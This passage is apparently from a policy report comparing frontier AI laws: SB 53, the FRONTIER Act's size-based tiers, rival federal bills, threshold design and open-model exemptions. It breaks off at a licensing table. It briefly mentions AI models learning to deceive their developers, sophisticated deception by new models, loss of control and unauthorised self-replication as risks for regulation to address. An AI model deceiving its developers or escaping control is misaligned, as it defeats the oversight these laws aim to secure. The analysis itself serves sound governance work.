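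The filings are also difficult to assess. Developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites, and they may put the required information in the model documentation they already publish. The legislature found that the major developers were publishing frameworks voluntarily before SB 53. A framework on a company's website in 2026 is therefore poor evidence of what the law changed, though the company now has a legal duty to follow it.

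Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymised summary of incidents from 1 January 2027. The Attorney General's first report on whistleblowers and the Department of Technology's recommendations are due at the same time. A low number in the incident summary would be hard to interpret, because few events meet the law's definition of an incident.

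In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November 2026, Singer, Bateman and colleagues still treat some basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. They also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Better reporting forms and guidance could achieve some of that, but lowering the threshold for what counts as an incident would take another vote in the legislature.

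## The FRONTIER Act's three tiers and its rivals

The FRONTIER Act would replace much of what the three state laws require with a national law that has one more tier. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it as H.R. 9925 in July 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed regulations and receive developers' reports.

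### What each tier adds

As in the state laws, coverage starts at 10^26 operations. The two higher tiers depend on money, totaled over the previous 36 months and across affiliated companies. The tiers are cumulative, so a very large developer must meet every obligation in the table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any developer above 10^26 operations | Transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; incident reports within 72 hours; no knowingly false statements in transparency reports |
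| Large frontier developer | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Published safety framework; yearly outside audit; yearly registration and a fee; regular summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months; written responses to its recommendations |

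The yearly audit only covers whether a developer has followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every time. The verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, must judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. Under the U.S. House text, they are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each.

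That test is more permissive than it may sound. A model expected to bring $20 billion in benefits could pass despite a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected damage would be $10 billion. The UK's nuclear regulator, by contrast, treats some risks as unacceptable.

A very large developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond to a report, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. The developer must send that opinion to the Commerce Department and publish a redacted copy of the original report. The bill doesn't require the developer to adopt the report's recommendations, though Commerce could write regulations on when corrective action is mandatory. Verification also starts late, because developers have a year to hire a verifier after Commerce licenses the first one with capacity.

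The lowest tier resembles California's and likewise requires no testing. A developer's transparency reports must include any catastrophic risk assessments it made under its safety framework, but this tier doesn't require a framework.

But the bill is stricter with these smaller developers in two ways. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, for each day the violation continues, against any frontier developer, whereas California and New York fine only the large ones. It also requires developers to report theft of a model's files or loss of control over a model even if nobody is hurt. The July break-in at Hugging Face would probably have qualified as a loss of control.

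### Tiers based on size, not capability

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the requirements as "based on the size of a frontier AI developer". Some press accounts describe them differently. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) wrote that obligations would depend on what a system can do and would be lightest for companies using other firms' AI.

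The bill's text doesn't support either statement. None of the tier definitions mentions capability, and a company that only uses other firms' models has no duties under the bill. The mistake is understandable, since Obernolte's office also calls the bill "risk-based" and a large developer's framework has to deal with dangerous capabilities. But those capabilities don't determine the developer's tier; they only affect what it does within that tier.

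The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the sponsors' first version, also used size but measured it by revenue alone. The June discussion draft exempted developers with $50 million or less in revenue the previous year, even if their models exceeded 10^26 operations. Developers with more than $500 million, the same threshold as in California, needed both a framework and a licensed verifier. Those in between had only reporting duties.

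The following table applies both versions to five hypothetical developers, all above 10^26 operations and with steady revenue.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | AI spending over 36 months | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory without a product | $10 million | $4 billion | Exempt | Lowest tier |
| Growing laboratory | $300 million | $2 billion | Reporting duties only | Large |
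| Retailer with a small AI team | $50 billion | $400 million | Framework and verifier | Lowest tier |
| Established laboratory | $1 billion | $12 billion | Framework and verifier | Large, no verifier |
| Leading laboratory | $4 billion | $15 billion | Framework and verifier | Very large |

The July version extended the lightest duties to more companies and reserved the heaviest for fewer. It also lowered the threshold for having to publish a framework, at least for companies that spend heavily on AI. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, said that tying coverage to research and development spending would spare smaller innovators unnecessary paperwork. Nobody seems to have explained publicly why the figures are $1 billion and $10 billion.

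A developer falls into a tier only if it meets both money tests. The retailer in the table has enough revenue but does too little AI work to count as large. The laboratory without a product does enough AI work but has too little revenue. Its exemption is more worrying, since $4 billion could pay for a very capable model. The established laboratory spends enough to count as very large, but its three-year revenue of $3 billion is below the $5 billion threshold. It therefore needs no verifier, even if its models are as dangerous as the leading laboratory's.

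Spending will usually determine whether a company falls in the middle tier. Revenue of $50 million over three years is less than $17 million a year, which almost any successful AI company would exceed. The $1 billion spending test is much harder to meet than the compute threshold. Based on Heim and Koessler's price trend, $1 billion would pay for more than 25 final training runs of 10^26 operations at 2026 prices, excluding the cost of staff and experiments.

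Under the bill, both figures are recalculated at the start of every month. A company that begins spending $100 million a month on AI would reach $1 billion after ten months. If the law were fully in effect by then, the company would have 90 days to publish a framework. California's test uses the previous calendar year, so it can take much longer to cover a fast-growing company.

The bill's definition of an affiliate may need fixing. The bill counts the revenue and spending of affiliates, but read literally, it defines an affiliate as a company linked to another *through an intermediary*. A laboratory owned directly by a large corporation might then not have to count its parent's revenue and spending. This is probably a drafting error, because it would defeat the purpose of counting affiliates.

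### Thresholds that can rise but not fall

The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to review whether an increase is justified and publish the reasons.

This review is supposed to set thresholds that include developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude others, taking account of inflation, cheaper training and better algorithms. Inflation is a reason to raise the money thresholds, but better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If the Under Secretary concluded that models at 2 × 10^25 had become dangerous, only Congress could bring them under the Act. It is also unclear whether the Under Secretary could reverse a mistaken increase.

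Like California's approach, the one-way power protects companies from a sudden extension of the law. But it makes the initial numbers much more important, and it rests on the assumption that they are more likely to cover too many developers than too few. The European Commission, by contrast, can move its compute threshold in either direction.

### Emergency orders at every tier

The bill also has a trigger based on risk. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's and sets the same minimum scale of harm.

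No money test applies here, so the Secretary could stop a model from the laboratory that has no product as readily as one from the leading laboratory. The Secretary still could not stop a model below 10^26 operations, however dangerous it was.

The Secretary can first issue a provisional suspension order on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and reach a decision within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed only on a new finding. A suspension could therefore last 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding to renew it.

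Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse, the developer could apparently never challenge it in court on any other grounds. Violating an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could be imprisoned for up to ten years.

The Secretary would know much less about smaller developers than about the largest ones. A very large developer's verifier must alert the Secretary within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. For developers in the lowest tier, the Secretary would rely mainly on incident reports, which may arrive after the damage, and on tips from the public. So although the Secretary would have the same power to intervene at every tier, they would probably be less likely to use it in time with smaller developers.

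The section would also bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. This matters to developers because Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The bill might not have prevented that, since officials could still act on other grounds, such as export controls, if imminent catastrophic risk was not a substantial part of the reason.

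### Overriding state law

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would have barred states from enforcing any law that specifically regulated the development of AI models. "Preemption" means that federal law overrides state law. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would leave state frontier laws such as Illinois's in place. This appears to conflict with the draft's wording, which barred states from keeping such laws "in effect".

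The July bill narrowed the override to three subjects, all concerning catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases, and pass laws that don't target AI developers. Their attorneys general could also receive developers' reports and sue to enforce the federal duties.

However, the July override has no expiry date, whereas the June one would have expired after three years along with the federal duties. The July override also applies to anyone who builds an AI model, including developers below the federal threshold. A state could not require a catastrophic-risk report from a company at 5 × 10^25 operations, even though the company would have no duties under federal law. If the Under Secretary later raised the threshold, the developers released from federal duties would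 not become subject to state ones.

The meaning of "new" is also uncertain. The bill bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and a state could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53 as a target, but the bill does not.

### Other proposals in Congress

Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating its own draft bill. According to The Straits Times, the bill would require developers of the most powerful models to test them, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain a security programme. The newspaper mentions no tiers based on size, so the draft appears to cover a single group of developers.

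The draft would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk, using the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but only with a judge's approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts before the courts are involved. Requiring approval first better protects developers against a mistaken or political order, but even a short delay could matter if a model were already out of control. Anthropic had recently been subject to a suspension, which may explain why it prefers to require a judge's approval.

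The draft would also override some state laws, including California's. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a different approach. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, described a duty of care that would require companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. These details came from unnamed aides and others close to the talks, and no text was public by mid-September.

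A duty of care is a standard, so even without tiers it could require more of developers whose models are more dangerous. But the senators would still have to define whom it covers. Stan reports that the duty would apply to models with "the most advanced capabilities", but a developer couldn't tell from that phrase whether its model qualifies.

A rival House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million the previous year. On that description, a new system would not be covered until it had been on sale for some time. The bill also excludes incidents that happen during structured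 testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Tiers | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Developers above 10^26 operations | Three | Secretary of Commerce, with court review later |
| Anthropic's draft | Developers of the most powerful models | Apparently one | Government, with a judge's prior approval |
| Senate talks | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Not settled | Government, subject to court challenge |
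| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems meeting a training-cost and a revenue test | One | Department of Homeland Security |

### Supporters, critics and the November rewrite

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act mainly want one set of rules for the whole country. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a December panel that inconsistent state laws are especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His group has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions about AI adoption.

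The argument is much stronger for AI laws in general than for frontier laws, because California, New York and Illinois have closely related frontier laws and small businesses don't train models with 10^26 operations. The better argument for a federal law is that it could create powers the states have not, such as powers to license verifiers and issue emergency orders.

Critics fear that Congress will stop the states from doing more. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft turned a floor into a "federal ceiling". That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One of them, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, said at the December panel that three years is "a lifetime in AI". That objection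 applies more strongly to the July bill, whose override has no end date.

The July changes won over some sceptics. According to Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside auditing of AI developers, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far but still wanted improvements. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, titled its statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

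On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Neither account mentions a change to the three tiers.

A federal floor would answer the critics' main complaint, but someone would have to decide which law is more protective, a problem that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises. The tiers make this harder because neither law is more protective for every company. California requires a framework from the retailer in the earlier table, while the July bill does not. For the growing laboratory with $300 million in yearly revenue, the federal bill is stricter.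 Whoever decides might therefore have to compare the laws duty by duty or even developer by developer.

Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but by the start of December he still had not backed Trahan's changes. Trahan may go ahead without him, since Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

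## Revenue, spending and open release as second tests

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use training compute to decide which developers they cover, then revenue or spending to decide how extensive each developer's duties are. The EU AI Act uses open release as its second test, reducing some duties for developers that release their models openly. Some proposals make company size the main test.

### What a second test is for

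A test of firm size can spare small firms paperwork or direct more scrutiny at large ones, and Bommasani and colleagues mention an older example of each. The US Fair Labor Standards Act exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from record-keeping duties. The Federal Reserve gives closer scrutiny to US banks with at least $250 billion in assets because the failure of such a bank could damage the whole financial system.

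California's $500 million revenue threshold mainly identifies developers that can afford the duties. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) directs the state's Department of Technology to keep the definition of a large frontier developer aimed at "well-resourced" ones. Size is also somewhat connected to harm, since a fault in a model with 500 million users affects more people than the same fault in one with 5,000. But a regulator can infer little from size about the chance that a single user gets help making a pathogen.

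Legislators may also want a test that still works when developers change how they build models. If a laboratory moves half its computing from training to inference, its models' training compute falls, but its budget may stay the same.

No single figure is a good measure of both whether a company can afford an audit and whether it could build a dangerous model. A revenue test would treat a start-up with $2 billion of investors' money and no sales as a small business, even though it could do both.

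### What each test measures, and how to get around it

A company's revenue roughly indicates how much it can pay and how widely people use its products. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer knows its tier soon after 1 January and stays in it all year.

Brookings reports a worry that companies might structure their operations to keep revenue under $500 million. SB 53 blocks the simplest method, moving sales into a sister company, by counting affiliates' revenue. Accounting choices are harder to police. Suppose a cloud company sells $600 million of access to a laboratory's model and passes on $400 million. If the cloud company is the laboratory's sales agent, the laboratory's gross revenue is $600 million. If the cloud company is instead a customer, the laboratory's revenue is only $400 million, which keeps it in California's lower tier. A laboratory can also stay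 in that tier by selling very little and keeping its best model for its own research, although large developers must manage the risks of internal use under SB 53.

Development spending measures effort and usually rises before revenue does. Companies also plan it, so a developer can often tell a year ahead that it will cross a spending threshold. Deciding which spending counts is difficult. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act counts spending on AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however the company treats it in its accounts. A developer therefore can't exclude a purchase of training chips by recording it as a long-term asset.

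But that definition isn't limited to general-purpose models. A carmaker's spending on self-driving software would count towards the $1 billion, so a carmaker that met the revenue test could enter the middle tier by developing one modest frontier model. The definition also counts safety work. A developer spending $990 million could cross the threshold by hiring more testers, so the law could discourage the testing a safety law should encourage.

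The length of the period a test covers also matters. Under a yearly test, a developer could postpone a large purchase from December to January to stay under a spending threshold. The FRONTIER Act's 36-month window makes such a delay much less useful, but a company that stops training models might remain in its tier for nearly three years.

SB 1047 used the cost of a training run, which applies to the model rather than the firm. A developer can estimate this cost beforehand, but the final figure depends on the price of computing and on how many failed attempts count. SB 1047 used average cloud prices, so a company with its own cheap chips gained no advantage. If the test applied to each model separately, a developer could still avoid it by building a system from many cheaper models, even if their total cost was well above the limit.

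The open-release test depends on what the developer does with the finished model, a decision the developer controls and knows about before anyone else. Unlike the results of the revenue and spending tests, its result can change overnight and can't change back, because people keep the copies they have downloaded.

### The case for regulating developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. They distinguish a law's trigger, which determines whom it covers, from its substance, which is what it requires. They want both to focus mainly on the company, but take no position on how strict the requirements should be.

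Their case against compute triggers relies partly on o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason before answering and released in September 2024. It did much better than other frontier models in mathematics and coding. A far smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models in those subjects, and they think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

They also list questions that a compute rule would have to settle. If a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does all its later use count as training? If a covered model produces a more efficient design, does the law cover a small model built on it? They accept that legislators could answer these questions, but they worry that states would answer them differently and that the answers would have to be technical and frequently revised.

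A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would avoid the counting, but it would give developers a reason not to look for such capabilities. This is a serious problem as long as the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about their models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are also skeptical of regulating uses. They cite Texas HB 1709, a 2025 bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs and services. They argue that an employer that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement. Rules for users also do little about a model that learns to deceive its developer during training, since users usually can't detect the problem.

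They argue that many risks come from the company's conduct as a whole rather than from the properties of a model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check. Other risks come from combining models. A developer might have a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model with that knowledge, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone.

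Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking and medicine. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, because a drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become riskier through something its maker does later. But a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank's own processes fail, so much of banking law applies to the bank itself. They think AI developers are more like banks, since a widely used model needs constant monitoring for new attacks.

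A company-based law also has a practical advantage, because it would not need a legal definition of a new model. SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, so someone has to decide when a modification is substantial. Under a company-based law, a developer could instead report at regular intervals on new capabilities in any of its systems, and again before a major decision.

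Their sample trigger has no compute condition and covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer it only as an illustration, and say a compute trigger combined with company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step. SB 53, which became law less than three months later, comes close to that combination. It requires large developers' frameworks to cover internal governance, security and the company's own use of its models.

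### Two objections they answer themselves

One objection is that a developer could divide its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that US courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in corporate, bankruptcy, labour and banking law, and that there are so few companies at the frontier that a sham would be obvious. This is a good answer to the worry about sham subsidiaries, but it works less well for a real dispute over whether an engineer's salary counts as spending on general AI research or on some other product.

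The other objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to models well behind the frontier. They reply that the largest developers would still need their own regime because they would pose distinctive risks, such as sophisticated deception by the newest models. For everyone else, they admit that they "do not have any very good answer", but suggest investing heavily in more resilient infrastructure. They doubt that strict limits on possessing powerful models would work without close international coordination, and fear that trying to enforce such limits would threaten personal liberty.

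Regulating the biggest developers is a good way to learn about new risks early, but it is likely to miss some models that could help someone build a weapon.

Their claim that a spending threshold needs updating less often is probably true if the aim is to identify the leading companies, because the leaders change more slowly than their models. If the aim is to cover every model above a certain level of danger, a dollar figure goes out of date much as a compute figure does, because developers can reach the same capability with less money as methods improve.

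### Four developers under three tests

Anthropic's proposals combine a compute threshold with a test of revenue or spending. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* describes an early version, which would have covered companies with about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. Anthropic's draft federal bill builds on this framework, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

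Anthropic's proposed revenue threshold rose from about $100 million to $500 million. SB 53's threshold rose in the same way in 2025, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed to opponents' concerns. Anthropic has an obvious interest in where the threshold is set, although its test would cover Anthropic itself.

The table applies the tests to four invented developers. Each has had steady revenue and AI spending for three years, and the figures include affiliates. Only $50 million of the conglomerate's revenue comes from AI, while the other three developers earn nearly all of their revenue from it.

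| Developer | Largest training run | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI spending | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | 3 × 10^26 | $6 billion | $8 billion | Upper tier | Very large | Covered |
| Well-funded start-up | 1.5 × 10^26 | $40 million | $1.5 billion | Lower tier | Large | Covered |
| Conglomerate with a small AI arm | 1.1 × 10^26 | $40 billion | $200 million | Upper tier | Lowest tier | Not covered |
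| Foreign developer of open models | 6 × 10^25 | $150 million | $600 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The established laboratory is in the top group under all three tests, and the foreign developer is in it under none. The other two developers are in it under some tests but not others.

California does not require a safety framework from the start-up, because its annual revenue of $40 million is far below the $500 million threshold. The FRONTIER Act does require one, because the start-up has earned $120 million over 36 months and the Act's threshold is $50 million. If it earned $15 million a year, its total would be $45 million and it would drop to the lowest tier, even with the same models and research budget. Anthropic's test covers it in both cases because spending alone is enough. That seems the most sensible result, since if the full duties cost $5 million a year,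 they would be about a third of one percent of the start-up's AI spending.

The conglomerate is in California's upper tier because the law counts all revenue, including sales of groceries or insurance. Under the FRONTIER Act, its $600 million of AI spending over three years keeps it out of the middle tier. Anthropic's test excludes it altogether. California's result looks silly if the purpose is to find the leading AI developers. It is easier to defend if the purpose is to spare companies that can't afford to comply, since the conglomerate plainly can and has trained a frontier model.

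The foreign developer is the most worrying case. It falls below the compute threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. It exceeds Anthropic's lower compute threshold but meets neither the revenue test nor the spending test, partly because it gives its model away. Other companies can then sell access to the model and keep the money, so the developer's revenue understates how many people use the model.

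If the company's next model took 2 × 10^26 operations, the company would enter California's lower tier and the FRONTIER Act's middle tier but fall outside Anthropic's test. Its existing model would already be in the EU Act's upper tier if it were on the EU market, regardless of the company's revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger would cover only the laboratory and the start-up.

### What firms have done near size thresholds

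Brookings uses the term "regulatory cliff" for the worry that firms will stay just under a threshold. There is good evidence from other fields that firms respond to such cliffs, and the best known comes from France.

A French company that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff, and follow a more demanding procedure for large layoffs. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied data on the population of French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally declines smoothly as firm size increases. In France, there were unusually many firms just below 50 employees, and the number fell by more than half between 49 and 50. There were also fewer firms above 50 than the normal pattern predicted.

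The economists compared the actual distribution with the one their model predicted without the rules. They estimated that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour for firms. French wages adjust only partly to such costs, so the economists put the overall loss at about 3.4% of GDP. The loss would be much smaller if wages were fully flexible.

Some of the bulge may reflect what firms reported rather than how many people they hired. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010), in a study for the French statistics office Insee, found that the break at 50 employees was much weaker in social security records than in tax data. This is a reason for AI laws to prefer figures that an auditor or a supplier can confirm.

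American companies have changed their behavior in response to a financial threshold. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies with less than $75 million of shares held by the public got extra time to comply with expensive rules on financial controls. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that these companies invested less than comparable ones and paid more cash to shareholders. They also reduced the number of shares held by outsiders and released more bad news, both of which help keep the value of publicly held shares down.

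These studies are good evidence that some firms will avoid a threshold when doing so is cheap, but their numbers don't apply to AI. A French firm could stay at 49 employees by not hiring one person. An AI developer whose revenue was about to grow from $400 million to $800 million would have to give up more than $300 million in sales to stay in California's lower tier. It wouldn't do that to save a few million dollars on audits and paperwork. Developers are more likely to use cheaper methods, such as trimming a training run that would barely pass 10^26 operations or choosing a favourable accounting treatment.

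The heaviest duties could produce more avoidance. A developer close to the FRONTIER Act's $10 billion spending threshold might postpone some work to avoid having a licensed verifier inside the company. But it would have to keep its 36-month total below the threshold every month while its competitors kept spending.

Nobody will be able to measure the effect as the French study did, because Brookings estimates that SB 53 applies in practice to about five to eight companies, too few to form a visible bulge. But with so few companies, officials can individually examine each one near a threshold.

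### The EU's open-source exemption

To count as open under the EU Act, a model must have a licence that lets anyone freely access, use, modify and redistribute it. The provider must also publish the model's weights, the numerical values that training produces, and information on its architecture and use.

Providers that meet these conditions don't have to draw up technical documentation for regulators or prepare information for companies that build on the model. Those outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. All of them still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training content, because publishing the weights doesn't reveal what was in the training data.

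The Commission's July 2025 guidelines define open source narrowly. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it restricts companies with very large numbers of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, so Llama 3.1 probably isn't open source under the Act. The provider also can't charge for the model. Otherwise a company could publish its weights to avoid the documentation duties and still sell the model.

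The exemption for open models ends when a model has systemic risk, so crossing the 10^25 threshold adds more duties for providers of open models than for providers of closed ones. Suppose a provider outside the EU releases an open model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations. It has two basic duties, the copyright policy and the training summary. If the next version uses 1.1 × 10^25 operations, the provider takes on the three duties it was exempt from, plus all the upper-tier duties. A provider of closed models that crosses the same threshold adds only the upper-tier duties, because it already had the other five.

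According to one of the Act's recitals, early notification is especially important for open models because providers may find it harder to take the necessary measures once a model is public.

### Open release in the US laws

Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act exempts open models. SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy. A frontier developer that publishes weights must therefore publish a transparency report, as it would for a closed model. The New York and Illinois laws are similar enough to California's that they probably treat open models the same way. SB 53 does require California's Department of Technology to consider the open-source community's views when it reviews the law's definitions.

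The FRONTIER Act lists releasing weights as an example of a deployment change that can count as a substantial modification, if the change requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that already sold access to a model would probably need a new report before publishing its weights. Anthropic's framework would have a similar effect, because covered developers would have to produce new documentation when they deploy a model under materially weaker safeguards than before.

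Open release removes some of a US developer's duties. California requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they protect "unreleased" weights, and the FRONTIER Act requires the same for "nonpublic" weights. Once weights are published they can't be stolen, so the developer no longer has to protect them or report their theft.

The federal emergency powers would also be much weaker against an open model. A suspension order would apply to modified versions of the model, including fine-tuned ones, unless the order provided otherwise. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted in concert with them. Someone who had already downloaded the weights and was running them independently would probably not be covered. Even if they were, officials would have to find the copy before they could enforce the order.

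### Whether openness should lower or raise the duty

People who favour lighter duties point out that open release already serves some of the law's aims, because outsiders can test the model without the developer's permission and smaller companies can build on it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that regulators should look at marginal risk, meaning the danger an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. They found that most research on misuse had not measured this. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reached a compatible conclusion in July 2024, advising the government to monitor open models but not yet to restrict them.

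The case for heavier duties is that open release removes the developer's later chances to prevent harm. Users can fine-tune away a model's refusals and decline updates, and the developer can't see what they do with it. Seger and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some future models may be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. They suggest developers could get many of the same benefits in other ways, such as giving researchers controlled access.

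Much of this disagreement is about how capable a particular model is. The 2024 advice concerned the models of its time, and evidence that those added little risk doesn't show that a much stronger model would also add little. Both sides could accept light duties for a weak model.

Whether a strong open model should face lighter obligations depends on the duty. Openness is a good reason to require less documentation, because people can inspect the model directly. It is also pointless to require a developer to monitor copies that it can't see. But the developer should have to test an open model more thoroughly before release than a closed one, because it can't fix or withdraw copies people have already downloaded if someone later finds a serious flaw.

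The EU's approach comes closest to this, since it relaxes the paperwork for smaller open models but requires testing for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, whatever its licence. In California, by contrast, a start-up could publish the weights of a frontier model without testing them for catastrophic risk. But the EU relies on the compute threshold to identify dangerous models, so a provider could release an open model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations without a safety evaluation. If the Commission later designated that model as posing systemic risk, copies would already be in circulation.

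## Proposals to license frontier AI by degree

California's SB 53, a disclosure law, lets a developer publish its transparency report and release its model on the same day, without government approval. A licensing law requires the developer to apply for and receive approval before release. The difference matters most when the government does nothing, because the developer can then release the model under a disclosure law but not under a licensing law.

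Mandatory testing falls in between. A law can make developers hand over a model for government tests but give officials no power to stop the release if the results are bad. (The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers rather than models, and its emergency orders require a finding of imminent danger.)

### What a licence can vary

The simplest licence covers the whole product and is either granted or refused. A legislature can instead license by stage, requiring approval to assemble the chips, start training, hold the finished weights or release the model.

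A licensing system can also vary the strictness of the review. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, proposes risk tiers with different requirements for training and deployment. Depending on the tier, training might require registration or advance approval of a safety plan. ControlAI, another advocacy group, combines a three-tier licensing system with bans on some capabilities, such as unauthorised self-replication.

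A licence can also limit how widely the developer may share the model, from a few vetted customers to anyone who wants to download it. Only one of the American proposals, a model bill from 2024, varied the stage, the strictness and the breadth of release.

### The first proposals, 2023 to 2025

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework in 2023. According to the text from Blumenthal's office, an independent body would have licensed companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. A company would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing its data and reporting incidents. The framework had no tiers and no numerical threshold for "sophisticated". Its conditions concerned the company's procedures, so a developer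 with good procedures might have obtained a licence for a dangerous model.

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, wrote a much more detailed scheme in April 2024. Its *Release* (2024) presents the scheme as model legislation, a draft for members of Congress to take up. The blogger thezvi goes through the draft section by section in *RTFB* and quotes its definitions. The draft sorted AI systems into four classes of concern.

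| Class | Trigger | Duties |
|---|---|---|
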